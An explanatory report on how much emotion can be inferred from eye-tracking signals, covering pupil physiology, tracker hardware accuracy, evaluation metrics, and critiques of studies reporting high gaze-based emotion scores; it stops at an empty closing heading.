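# How Much Emotion Gaze Alone Reveals, and What That Means for AI That Watches Its Users

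## Eye signals, valence and arousal

Gaze-based emotion recognition is the attempt to estimate how a person feels from recordings of their eyes. It is part of affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with machines that detect and respond to human emotion. Psychologists have looked for signs of emotion in the eyes since at least 1960, mostly with special equipment in dim laboratories. Laptops, phones, glasses and headsets now have cameras that can track an ordinary user's eyes, and the software that analyzes the recordings may be an AI assistant that can act on its estimate of the user's emotion.

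Suppose a man who owes two months' rent asks such an assistant to help him write to his landlord, with his laptop camera on. He reads the draft, looks back twice at the amount he owes, and looks down at the desk when the assistant asks about his job. He is blinking more than a minute ago, and his pupils have widened a little. How much of what he feels could the assistant work out from his eyes alone?

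In *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system*, an experiment close to his situation, people with and without symptoms of depression talked with a virtual avatar. They looked down slightly more often on negative topics than on neutral ones (1.01 against 0.89 on the study's frequency measure). But people differed from one another far more than this (the standard deviation was about 0.6), and the topic made no measurable difference to how often they averted their eyes. The average difference in looking down would therefore be of little use for judging one man in a single conversation.

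### What counts as an eye signal

A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, and a saccade is the quick jump to the next. From these two, researchers compute how soon the eyes reach something on a screen, how long they stay there in total (the dwell time) and how often they come back. In conversation, researchers also record whether a person looks into the other person's eyes (direct gaze) or away from them (averted gaze). In this report, "gaze alone" means only where the eyes point and how they move.

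Besides gaze, the camera may pick up pupil size (the diameter of the dark opening that lets light into the eye), blinks (brief closures of the lids) and eyelid closure (how far, and for how long, the lids cover the eye). Together with gaze, these make up the eye signals.

Much of the literature doesn't separate gaze from pupil size. *Emotion Recognition Using Eye-Tracking*, a review by Lim, Mountstephens and Teo (2020), begins its survey of useful features with pupil diameter and describes one system that combined pupil size, fixations, saccades and blinks in a single model. A good score from such a model is weak evidence that gaze alone reveals emotion, because the score may depend mostly on pupil size.

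The difference also matters because the man can choose to look away from the sum he owes but can't shrink his pupils at will. The review *Pupillometry* notes that researchers can measure a pupil's response whether or not the person is aware of it.

### Valence, arousal and whose emotion it is

Most of this research describes a feeling with two numbers: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and arousal, which is how calm or activated the person is. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2025) uses anger and excitement as an example, since arousal is high in both and only valence separates them. Low-arousal feelings differ in valence too, as with relaxing in a warm bath and being bored in a waiting room. A system that could read arousal perfectly but valence not at all could detect that the man with the rent arrears was worked up, but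 not whether he was dreading eviction or had just seen a way out.

A system may also estimate felt, displayed or perceived emotion. Felt emotion is what a person reports feeling. Researchers often collect it with the Self-Assessment Manikin, in which the person picks the figure that fits from a row of cartoons running from calm to agitated, or from unpleasant to pleasant. Listeners in *Fluctuation in Pupil Size and Spontaneous Blinks Reflect Story Transportation* used it to report their arousal as a story went on. Displayed emotion is what a person's behaviour shows, and perceived emotion is what somebody sees in a person, rightly or wrongly.

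Gaze does not always show what a person feels, and observers may read feelings into it that the person does not have. In *No evidence that gaze anxiety predicts gaze avoidance behavior*, Tönsing, Schiller and colleagues (2022) recorded 51 people who reported either very high or very low fear of eye contact while each got to know a stranger across a table. The high-fear group met the stranger's eyes as much as the low-fear group did, though the experiment was designed to detect a large difference and could have missed a modest one. In *The semantics of gaze in person perception*, observers watched videos of people listening to someone else and took frequent blinks and shifts of gaze as signs of restlessness. This result describes the observers' impressions and does not establish what the listeners felt.

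Whether a model estimates how people feel or how they appear to others depends on the labels used to train it. Of the 25 datasets that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 13 used only outside observers' judgements, six used only people's reports about themselves, and six used a mixture. A model trained on observers' labels learns to predict how a person would look to a stranger. Saying that such software "detects how users feel" assumes that observers judge those feelings correctly.

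### The pupil follows arousal, mostly

The strongest physiological reason to expect a signal comes from pupil size, which gaze alone does not include. The dilator muscle widens the pupil, and the sphincter muscle narrows it. The autonomic nervous system controls both, along with the heart, the sweat glands and much else that works without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch, which readies the body for action, activates the dilator. Its parasympathetic branch activates the sphincter, so the pupil also widens when that branch becomes less active.

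Eckhard Hess and James Polt made the idea that pupil size reveals emotion famous in 1960 with a small experiment. According to *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess* (de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021), four men and two women looked at five pictures. When they saw a partially nude woman, the men's pupils grew by 18% in area and the women's by 5%. When they saw a mother and baby, the men's grew by 5% and the women's by 25%. Hess later argued that pupils widen at pleasant sights and shrink at unpleasant ones, which, if true, would make pupil size a measure of valence.

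Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008) tested the claim in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*. They showed 27 students 96 grey pictures for six seconds each. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, and the three sets were matched for brightness because light also changes pupil size. From about two seconds in, pupils were wider for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. Among the most arousing pictures, pleasant and unpleasant ones had the same effect. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating that depends on the sympathetic branch, also rose for both kinds of emotional picture. Heart rate slowed most for unpleasant pictures and did not track pupil size. Together, these results suggest that sympathetic arousal widened the pupils.

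De Winter and colleagues then repeated five of Hess's studies with 182 people in one experiment and 147 in another. Arousing words widened pupils, and so did hard multiplication. The differences between men and women did not reappear. The multiplication result makes it harder to read emotion from pupils, since mental arithmetic alone can widen them.

So pupil size should indicate something about arousal and little about valence, though there is some contrary evidence. Kirwan, Başkent and Wagner (2025), in *The Time Course of the Pupillary Response to Auditory Emotions*, played emotional speech-like sounds, music and cries to 21 listeners and found that valence affected pupil size more than arousal did. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional valence through pupil*, also report a valence signal in the pupil, but it predicted valence barely better than chance until they held arousal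 and picture detail fixed. These studies are small and tightly controlled, and they aren't enough to support Hess's simple rule. The review by Lim and colleagues still repeats that rule, stating that pupils grow when a person has a positive feeling.

### Attention goes to emotional things

The best argument that gaze alone reveals emotion is that people look at what matters to them, and emotional things matter. In *Eye movement related brain responses to emotional scenes during free viewing*, viewers' first saccade was more likely to go to a pleasant or unpleasant picture than to a neutral one, with no difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The effect is not very strong. In *Selective and prolonged attention to emotional scenes in humans and bonobos*, about 55% of people's first fixations landed on the emotional scene of a pair, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

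The evidence is less settled on whether people look more at negative images than positive ones. In *Effects of stimulus emotional content on gaze pattern*, Castellanos-Chacón, Arias-Otero and colleagues (2026) showed 122 people four photographs at once for eight seconds: one of something negative, such as weapons or poverty, one of something positive, one of people doing dull things, and one of plain objects. Participants looked first and longest at the negative picture, then the positive one, then the people, then the objects. But the type of picture and the viewer's gender together accounted for only about 2% to 10% of the variation in the gaze measures.

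*Emotional Content Modulates Attentional Visual Orientation During Free Viewing of Natural Images* (Astudillo, Muñoz and Maldonado, 2018) recorded gaze and pupil size together, which makes it the most useful experiment for separating the two signals. Its 28 volunteers looked freely at mosaics of nine pictures, three negative, three neutral and three positive. Dwell time clearly distinguished emotional pictures from neutral ones but barely distinguished positive from negative. Among the emotional pictures, arousal ratings made no difference to how long people looked, while valence ratings made a small one. Pupils did respond to arousal, widening more when the eyes moved to a more arousing picture.

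The dwell-time result fits poorly with the wider literature. According to *From Abstract Symbols to Emotional (In-)Sights*, most studies of emotional pictures support an effect that depends on arousal, not valence. On either reading, attention should make gaze differ between emotional and neutral content, but gaze would indicate at most weakly whether the content is good or bad.

All of these experiments are limited because their labels apply to the pictures. When the man looks back at the sum he owes, his gaze shows that it holds his attention, and an assistant that knows what is on the screen can guess why. The evidence that the sum is unpleasant comes from the words. A record of where he looked, without the page's contents, would reveal much less.

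### Looking at someone and looking away

Another line of reasoning links gaze to approach and avoidance. Angry and joyful people move towards others and might also look at them, while frightened and sad people withdraw and might look away. Adams and Kleck tested whether observers use this link in *Perceived Gaze Direction and the Processing of Facial Displays of Emotion*, and again in *Effects of direct and averted gaze* (2005). Direct gaze helped observers see anger and joy in a face, while averted gaze helped them see fear and sadness.

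Even if that pattern held everywhere, it would predict neither valence nor arousal well. Direct gaze could signal anger, which is unpleasant, or joy, which is pleasant, so it doesn't indicate valence. Averted gaze is a poor guide to arousal because fear is an activated state and sadness is usually a quiet one. Only averted gaze might give a slight hint about valence, since fear and sadness are both unpleasant.

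The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Emotional Gaze*, Liang, Zou and colleagues (2021) asked 44 students in China to rate neutral faces on a seven-point scale. The students rated faces with averted eyes as angrier (2.51) than faces with direct gaze (1.94). Liang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be culture, since direct eye contact can seem disrespectful in much of East Asia, or the photographs they used. All of this work concerns perceived emotion. People also look towards and away from each other to manage whose turn it is to speak, as reviewed in *The Role of Eye Gaze in Regulating Turn Taking in Conversations*, so the man who looked down at his desk may simply have been about to answer.

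### How to read the scores

Studies of these systems report a few standard scores, and a poor system can look good on the wrong one.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely estimates rise and fall with the labels. Suppose the man rates his own valence at four moments, on a scale from −1 to 1, as −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a system estimates 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Each time his rating rises by 0.4, the estimate rises by 0.2, so r is 1, the maximum. If the system swapped its two middle estimates, r would drop to 0.8. An r of 0 means there is no straight-line relation, and a negative r means the estimates tend to fall as the ratings rise. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relation accounts for, so an r of 0.3 accounts for only 9%.

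That perfect score of 1 hides a bad mistake: at his lowest moment, the system put him at neutral. Concordance, or CCC, catches this. With m₁ and s₁ for the average and standard deviation of the labels, and m₂ and s₂ for those of the estimates, the formula is

CCC = 2 · r · s₁ · s₂ ÷ [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²]

In the example, the labels average 0 with a variance (s₁²) of 0.2, and the estimates average 0.3 with a variance of 0.05. The numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.09, or 0.34, so CCC is 0.59, although r is 1. CCC is lower because the estimates are too positive on average and vary too little.

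Other studies sort moments into classes, such as calm and activated. If 80 of 100 short clips are calm and 20 are activated, a system that labels every clip calm is right 80% of the time. A better system that finds 10 of the 20 activated clips and wrongly flags 10 calm ones is also right 80% of the time, but the two differ in F1 score. *Emotion Detection Based on Pupil Variation* (Lee, Pei and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of F1 as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct and recall is the share of real cases it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The better system scores 0.50 on activated clips and 0.875 on calm ones, for a macro F1 of 0.69. The system that labels everything calm scores 0 on activated clips and 0.89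 on calm ones, for a macro F1 of 0.44.

Chance level is the score a system could get without looking at anyone's eyes. When classes are equally common, chance accuracy is one divided by the number of classes. Kirwan and colleagues set it at 25% for listeners choosing among four emotions and 16.7% for six. When classes are unequal, the accuracy to beat is the share of the most common class, which is 80% for the clips above. Guessing by coin toss on those clips would give a macro F1 of about 0.45. For correlation and concordance, chance is 0. Results from small tests deserve extra suspicion because guessing by coin toss gets six or more out of ten right about 38% of the time.

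## Check what the camera can measure and how the estimate is made

An emotion estimate depends on the quality of the eye recording, and a laptop camera records eyes far less well than laboratory equipment does. Most of the difference is in sampling rate and angular error. The sampling rate, in hertz (Hz), is how many times a second a device measures the eyes. The angular error is the average angle between the measured gaze direction and the true one. For someone sitting 60 cm from a screen, one degree of error is about one centimetre on the screen.

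### Laboratory trackers

A laboratory tracker shines infrared light, which people can't see, at the eye. The light makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts in the camera image relative to this reflection, and the software converts the shift into a gaze direction. The software first needs a gaze calibration, in which the person looks at several points at known positions.

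The EyeLink 1000 is the usual standard of comparison. *EasyEyes*, a paper on online vision testing, gives a figure of 0.5° for it. The current version samples at 500 to 2000 Hz, according to *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026). At 2000 Hz, it takes 60 measurements during a 30-millisecond saccade, while a camera running at 30 frames a second would take about one picture.

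Gaze, pupil size, blinks and eyelid closure can all be measured from such a recording, though even here pupil size needs care. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* explains that trackers estimate pupil size by counting the pupil's dark pixels or fitting an ellipse to them, and that a pupil of constant size looks smaller when the eye turns away from the camera. A glance to the side can therefore look like a drop in arousal unless the software corrects for it.

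### Headsets and glasses

Virtual reality headsets have small cameras a few centimetres from the eyes. In *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation*, Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) had 30 students do the same tasks on three headsets, which sampled at 90 to 120 Hz. The median error was 1.04° on the Meta Quest Pro, 1.50° on the HTC VIVE Pro Eye and 2.41° on the HTC VIVE Focus Vision. These figures are favourable because a chin rest held each student's head still. Error also grew away from the centre of the view, rising from 0.55° to 2.05° on the Pro Eye.

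Headsets differ in which other eye signals they record. Both HTC headsets recorded pupil size, but the Quest Pro did not. On the Pro Eye, all 30 students' pupils widened in a later task with a darker background, from an average of 3.61 to 4.71 mm, so software that infers arousal from pupil size also has to account for display brightness. A head-worn camera has an advantage in measuring pupils because its distance from the eye is nearly constant. *One size does not fit all*, a study of mental states, used a head-worn tracker to record pupil diameter in millimetres 120 times a second.

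Chernysh and colleagues also found two faults that an average error would hide. When students closed their eyes for two seconds, the Quest Pro marked every sample as valid while the recorded gaze moved by about 10°, usually downwards. Software that relied on the valid mark could mistake closed eyes for a downward look. Meta supplies eyelid closure through a separate face-tracking interface, which the experiment did not record. On the Pro Eye, raising the eyebrows increased the median error from 0.60° to 2.51°, although the increase was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule about which students to include. If facial movements can change the gaze reading, a system described as using only gaze may also be picking up facial movements.

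Many smart glasses have no eye cameras. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 devices and lists eye-tracking cameras on HoloLens 2, Magic Leap and Aria, which researchers use for their wide range of sensors. Consumer and workplace glasses, such as Ray-Ban Meta, mainly give developers access to an outward-facing camera, microphones and motion sensors. A privacy reviewer should start with the list of sensors, because glasses with a camera may not be able to film the wearer's eyes.

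### Laptops and phones

An ordinary webcam has no infrared light, usually takes about 30 pictures a second, and shows each eye in a small part of the image. The largest recent test, by Belopolsky and Perdreau, had 505 people use their own computers. Both authors work for Chiasm, the company whose tracker they tested. The tracker's average error was 2.39 cm (about 2.3°) just after gaze calibration, 3.18 cm in the next test, and 3.77 cm (about 3.6°) after three minutes of a game that encouraged people to move their heads. The last figure is closer to normal use than the first. Wearing glasses increased the error.

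WebGazer, a free program that many online studies use, did worse in the same procedure, with an average error of 4.51 cm against 2.18 cm for a matching sample of Chiasm users. Other tests of WebGazer disagree widely:

- *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a median error of 3.72°, against 0.76° in the laboratory. Its measure was indirect: how far each viewer's average gaze fell from where everyone else looked in the same picture.
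- Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, tested the 2016 version on 20 people and found average errors between 10.3° and 13.6°, with the lower figure for denser calibration points.

So an accuracy figure for "webcam eye tracking" means little without the software version, the calibration and the conditions of the test.

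Many users would never calibrate an assistant's gaze tracking. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 58 people at a laptop without personal calibration. The models' average errors were 5.82 and 7.75 cm, though each was off by only about 2.3 cm for the person it tracked most accurately.

If the lines of the man's letter to his landlord are half a centimetre apart, an error of 3.77 cm covers about seven lines. The assistant might detect that he keeps returning to the lower half of the page, but it couldn't tell whether he was looking at the sum he owes or the sentences around it. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of webcam tracking, similarly concludes that the method gives valid results for larger areas of the screen and for long fixations. It also notes that sampling at 12 to 30 Hz limits the detection of rapid eye movements.

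Low sampling rates also affect timing. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* describes a comparison in which a webcam running at about 14 Hz recorded the same differences between groups as a 430 Hz laboratory tracker, but 500 to 800 milliseconds later. Software settings can also distort the record. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, the webcam software accepted only fixations between 80 and 400 milliseconds long, so it cut short or split any longer ones. Long fixations are more likely when people are working hard at something, and they might be the ones an emotion system needs.

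Pupil size is even harder to measure. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading*, filmed 48 people with the front camera of a tablet. The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, was only about 21 pixels wide, so a pupil that widened by half a millimetre would grow by only 0.9 of a pixel. The free face-tracking software they used marks the outer edge of the iris, which does not widen with arousal, and 93% of the variation in their measurements came from how large the face was in the picture. A product that estimates "pupil size" this way may mostly be measuring how close the user is to the screen.

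Software made for measuring pupils can do better, at least in controlled settings. *PupilSense* (Shah, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) presents an app that estimates pupil diameter from ordinary webcam video. *Webcam-Based Pain Measurement Using Pupillary Diameter* (Shamantseva, Polyakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a webcam system built for pain research and compares its accuracy with measurement by hand. *Webcam-based Pupil Diameter Prediction Benefits from Upscaling* (2024) describes two earlier methods, one that had an average error of 0.022 mm but needed two cameras, and another that needed the camera 10 cm from the face. In *Using smartphone pupillometer application to measure pupil size and light reflex*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a phone app on 50 volunteers. It often needed several attempts to get a usable image, and they call it "an unsuccessful prototype". A vendor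 who claims to read pupils from a laptop on a desk, in changing light, should be able to show a comparison with an infrared tracker under those conditions.

Blinks are easier for a webcam, since a blink usually lasts a tenth of a second or more and so appears in several frames.

| | Laboratory tracker | Headset with eye cameras | Webcam or phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 500–2000 Hz | 90–120 Hz | about 12–30 Hz |
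| Angular error | about 0.5° | about 1–2.4° | about 2–4° with a recent calibrated tracker; about 4–14° with WebGazer |
| Gaze | fixations and saccades in detail | fixations and larger saccades | the general area and long fixations |
| Pupil size | yes, with correction for gaze direction | on some models | unreliable outside controlled set-ups |
| Blinks and eyelid closure | yes | yes, but sometimes through a separate interface | mostly |

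Ma, Prescott and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Emotion Through Self-Supervised Eye Movement Reconstruction*, contrast the two ends of this range. They write that an EyeLink 1000 samples at 2000 Hz and can detect changes of 0.01° in the angle of the eye. Their own videos have 30 frames a second, and the software they used to find gaze direction had an average error of 9.1° on a standard set of test images. The frame rates can be compared directly, but the angles can't, because 0.01° is the smallest movement the tracker can detect and 9.1° is how far the software's estimates are from the true direction on average. The tracker's error is 0.5°, so the software's error is about 18 times as large, not the 900 times that comparing 9.1° with 0.01° would suggest.

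### The dispute over very small movements

Even the best video trackers may not measure the smallest eye movements correctly. During a fixation, the eyes drift and make tiny jumps called microsaccades, usually well under a degree. In *Small eye movements cannot be reliably measured by video-based P-CR eye-trackers* (2020), Holmqvist and Blignaut built a motor that turned a pair of artificial eyes in steps of known size, down to a sixtieth of a degree. They tested 11 video trackers on these eyes, along with an older, more expensive kind of tracker that follows two reflections from different parts of the eye and does not use the pupil.

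Most of the video trackers could detect small steps. Four experts could make out steps of 0.067° in recordings from an EyeLink 1000 Plus. But the trackers often got the size of a step wrong. For steps between about 0.17° and 1.67°, the EyeLink was off by 15.8% on average and the worst video tracker by 45%. That tracker also recorded a few leftward steps as rightward ones. The older kind of tracker was off by 3.8%, which is about the same as the motor's own error. Averaging more recordings wouldn't help much, because the same errors recurred whenever the eye pointed in the same direction. Holmqvist and Blignaut traced much of the problem to the reflection on the cornea. In one tracker it was about eight pixels wide, and a step of a sixth of a degree moved it by only 0.06 of a pixel.

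Nyström, Niehorster and colleagues (2023) replied in *The amplitude of small eye movements can be accurately estimated*, using computer simulations of how a camera records the pupil and the reflection. They agree that many current trackers may get the size of small saccades wrong, but they don't think this error is unavoidable in video tracking. If software first turns the image into pure black and white, the reflection may move by a fraction of a pixel without changing any pixels, until several flip at once and the estimated centre jumps. If the software uses the brightness of each pixel instead, the estimated centre moves smoothly because the pixels at the reflection's edge change gradually. They conclude that even very small movements can be measured accurately if the image has little noise and the pupil and reflection cover enough pixels, or if the software locates the reflection by brightness.

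The simulations show that accurate measurement is possible, but not that any particular tracker achieves it. A test with artificial eyes is better evidence about a given device. Neither kind of evidence supports measuring microsaccades with a webcam, which has no infrared reflection to follow and takes too few pictures per second. A claim to read emotion from microsaccades through a laptop camera would need extraordinary evidence.

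### From video to an emotion estimate

GLASS, a model built by Ma and colleagues, is a useful example of how an estimator works because it uses gaze direction from ordinary low-quality video. Their data were 3,997 videos of interviews with 978 survivors of the Auschwitz concentration camp, recorded from 1994 to 1998. Each video is about half an hour long and 320 by 240 pixels.

To locate the eyes, software finds the face in each frame and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes. The toolkit by Zeng and colleagues then rotates the image until the eyes are level and crops out the face and each eye. A hand on the cheek or a reflection in someone's glasses may cause errors here, and these carry through to every later step.

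**Compute gaze direction.** One of the two methods in that toolkit estimates a starting point o at the eye and a direction d. Every point along the line of sight is then o + t·d, where t is how far along the line it lies. If the screen is the flat surface z = 0, the line meets it where

t = −o_z ÷ d_z

and putting that t back into o + t·d gives the spot on the screen. If the man sits 60 cm away and looks 10° to the right of straight ahead, he is looking 60 × tan 10°, or 10.6 cm, to the right. An error of 9.1° would put the estimate about 9.6 cm from the right spot. GLASS skips the screen, since the survivors were talking to an interviewer. A program called OpenFace 2.0 gives it the direction of each eye as three coordinates, or six numbers per frame.

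**The recording is cut into windows.** A five-second window at 30 frames a second has 150 frames, or 900 numbers at six per frame. Windows often overlap, which can spoil a test if the same moment appears in both the training and test data. Ko and colleagues used 30-second windows that started every five seconds, so each shared 25 seconds with the next. To keep the two sets separate, they discarded the last five training windows before the test period. GLASS used five-second windows that started every three seconds, so each shared two seconds with the next.

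**Features can be chosen by hand or learned.** The traditional way is to summarise each window with a few statistics. Ma and colleagues used the mean and spread of each coordinate, its velocity and acceleration, and how the coordinates moved together. A neural network can instead learn useful patterns itself, but that usually takes a lot of labelled data, and emotion labels are scarce.

GLASS gets round the shortage with pretraining, which is training on a different task before the real one. The network received five seconds of eye movement and had to predict the next five. This needs no emotion labels, because the recording itself contains the answer, and it gave Ma and colleagues about 3.4 million examples. Training reduced a combined error,

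L = L_position + 0.2 × L_velocity

which penalises predictions that point the wrong way or move at the wrong speed. The network has an encoder, which turns the eye movement it receives into a compact description, and a decoder, which turns that description into a forecast. After pretraining, Ma and colleagues removed the decoder and put a small emotion model in its place. They hoped that an encoder good enough to forecast gaze would also have picked up patterns related to emotion.

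**Aligning windows with labels.** Ma and colleagues derived the emotion labels from the interview audio, not from survivors' own reports or observers' ratings. They averaged the outputs of two speech models trained on podcast recordings to score each spoken sentence from 0 to 1 on valence, arousal and dominance (roughly, how much in control a person seems). GLASS then predicted these three scores from the eye movements in the seconds leading up to them. The main set-up used 54,374 five-second windows.

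Ma and colleagues trained the emotion model on 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with five random splits. They do not say whether they kept each person's recordings on one side of the split. If they didn't, the test was not subject-independent, because it included people whose data were used in training. The model could then score well partly by recognising people. Someone whose voice the speech models always rate as gloomy, and who always looks slightly left of the camera, would be easy to predict whatever they felt at a given moment. Pretraining also used data from all but 49 of the 978 survivors, so it probably included unlabelled eye movements from most of the people in the emotion test.

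### What GLASS achieved

Ma and colleagues varied the amount of eye movement used as input and the length of the forecast in pretraining. The version of GLASS described below, which learned to forecast ten seconds, had the best correlations.

| Method | r, 2 seconds of input | r, 5 seconds | r, 10 seconds | Average miss, 10 seconds (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple eye statistics | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.110 |
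| Small neural network without pretraining | 0.166 | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| GLASS | 0.285 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 0.122 |

The best correlation, 0.297, is clearly higher than any from simple eye statistics, but it is still low. It accounts for about 9% of the variation in the labels (the correlation squared), compared with about 5% for the best result from simple eye statistics. GLASS followed the rises and falls of the labels better than the simpler methods did, but the last column shows that its estimates were on average further from the right value. The paper does not report concordance, which penalises that kind of error and would have been useful.

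Pretraining does seem to matter. With ten seconds of input, the same network scored only 0.167 when it was pretrained to forecast two seconds instead of ten. Ma and colleagues also conclude that longer stretches of eye movement predict emotion better, but their results are mixed. Predictions from simple statistics improved when the input grew from two seconds to five, while the small network got worse with every increase.

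The larger problem is that the labels came from speech models, so the 0.297 measures how well one model's estimates from the eyes agree with other models' estimates from the voice. The speech models were trained on podcasts and may have mislabeled the emotions of elderly people talking about Auschwitz. An eye model could predict such mistakes only by luck, so they could make gaze look less informative than it is. Voice and eyes can also change together for reasons other than emotion, which could make gaze look more informative than it is. For example, a person making a point forcefully may speak louder and look around more without feeling any different.

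Two further choices make the reported correlation hard to apply to ordinary conversation. Most of the speech models' estimates were close to the average, so Ma and colleagues increased the share of unusual ones, at least two standard deviations from the average, to a third of the data. Extreme cases tend to raise a correlation, so if the test data had the same mix, GLASS would probably do worse on a typical half hour of talk. The paper also gives only one correlation for valence, arousal and dominance together, so a reader can't tell whether GLASS learned anything about valence.

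The second test had better labels, which came from human listeners instead of a speech model. The people who transcribed the interviews had marked displayed emotions: 4,866 laughs, 1,952 sighs and 1,478 instances of crying or sobbing. GLASS had to use eye movements to tell the three apart. The best macro F1 was 0.367, from a version trained to forecast five seconds from two seconds of input. Simple eye statistics reached at most 0.290.

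With three classes, a system that ignores the eyes and guesses each behaviour as often as it occurs gets a macro F1 of about 0.333 by chance. GLASS scored slightly higher, and the simple statistics scored lower. GLASS's small advantage may not all come from gaze, because laughing and sobbing narrow the eyes and shake the head, which can disturb a camera's estimate of where someone is looking.

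## Check the accuracy reported for gaze alone

The correlation of about 0.3 that GLASS reached looks poor beside other results in this field. Several research groups report that they can sort people's emotions from their eyes with an accuracy of 70% or 80%, and a vendor could quote any of those figures. Most of the gap comes from how the groups set up their tests. Four questions help to work out how much of a headline score would survive with a new user doing something new:

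- Which eye signals did the model use?
- Was the test subject-independent?
- Could stimulus leakage explain the score?
- What is chance?

Researchers often use "gaze data" or "eye tracking" to mean everything an eye tracker records, even how far the person sits from the screen, so you can't tell from those terms whether a score is for gaze alone.

Recognising individual people may have helped GLASS score well. A subject-independent test prevents this by testing a model only on people who weren't in its training data. The usual method is leave-one-subject-out. With 24 people, researchers train the model on 23 and test it on the one left out, repeat this until each person has been left out once, and average the scores.

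**Stimulus leakage.** A model can also score well by recognising which clip or picture a person is viewing rather than what the person feels. In most experiments everybody watches the same clips, and each clip tends to produce the same emotion in most viewers. The clips also affect everyone's eyes in similar ways unrelated to emotion. A dark scene widens the pupils, and a face on the left of the screen draws the eyes left. If the dark scene comes from a horror film, the model can learn to associate wide pupils with "unpleasant". Leave-one-subject-out testing does not prevent this, because the person left out watched the same clips as everyone else. To rule it out, researchers have to hold out clips as well as people. A simpler check is to see how well a model does when given only the clip's label and no eye data. Accuracy that comes from leakage would not help a model judge the man at his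 laptop, since nobody in the training data has read his letter.

**Chance.** Besides the chance accuracy explained earlier, there is a simple ceiling on the macro F1 that blind guessing can get. Suppose a class makes up a share p of the real cases, and a system that ignores the eyes picks it a share q of the time. Over many cases its precision for that class is p and its recall is q, so its F1 is

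2 · p · q ÷ (p + q)

which is never more than the average of p and q. Across all K classes the p's add up to 1 and so do the q's, so the average F1 can't be more than 1/K. Blind guessing therefore gets a macro F1 of at most about 0.33 with three classes, 0.25 with four and 0.11 with nine.

An F1 for one class has no such ceiling. A system that always answers "high" finds every high case, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of cases that are high, which gives an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p). If half the cases are high, the system scores 0.67 without having learned anything.

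### A headline score of 0.77

In *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection*, Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues (2025) had 73 people watch 84 clips, each a few seconds long, in which actors spoke with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or no particular emotion. A short text before each clip asked the viewer to imagine talking with the person on the screen. After each clip, the viewer rated valence and arousal twice, once for the emotion they saw in the actor (perceived) and once for their own (felt). The researchers grouped the nine-point ratings into low, medium and high.

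Their highest macro F1 was 0.77, for perceived valence. The model that achieved it received eye-tracking data, readings of the room's light and temperature, the viewer's scores on a personality questionnaire, and a label for the emotion the actor was portraying. The results for other combinations of inputs show which of these the score depended on.

| Input (macro F1, three classes) | Perceived valence | Perceived arousal | Felt valence | Felt arousal |
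|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Eye tracking and room readings | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Eye tracking and personality | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Eye tracking and clip label | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Eye tracking, personality and clip label | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Clip label alone | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Without personality or clip labels, eye tracking scored between 0.28 and 0.36, about what blind guessing can get, even though the data included pupil size, fixations, saccades and which part of the actor's face the viewer looked at. The first model in the table had an F1 of only 0.07 for high felt arousal, so it was nearly useless for detecting when someone was worked up.

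The clip label alone scored 0.73 on perceived valence. This is unsurprising, because a viewer who has just watched an actor play a happy person will usually report seeing something pleasant. Adding eye tracking to the label raised the four scores by 0.01 to 0.04. Even that gain may not come from the eye tracking, because the label-only model was of a simpler type. Seikavandi and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter comparison would give both types the same inputs.

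Seikavandi and colleagues disclose all this, and their abstract credits the clip labels for the high scores on perceived emotion. They treat the label as context, which is reasonable because an assistant may well know what is on its user's screen. But most of the assistant's accuracy then comes from knowing what is on the screen, so a vendor who cites the 0.77 as evidence of what eyes reveal is misusing it.

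Personality made the biggest difference to felt arousal, raising the score from 0.36 to 0.52. But Seikavandi and colleagues say their data split was not strictly subject-independent, meaning that clips from the same person could appear in both the training and test data. A person's five personality scores are the same in every clip, so a model can use them to recognize the person and predict their other ratings from the ones it saw in training. Seikavandi and colleagues added random noise to the personality scores during training to discourage this, but it is hard to know whether that was enough without a test on new people.

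### Film clips and accuracies of 70% to 80%

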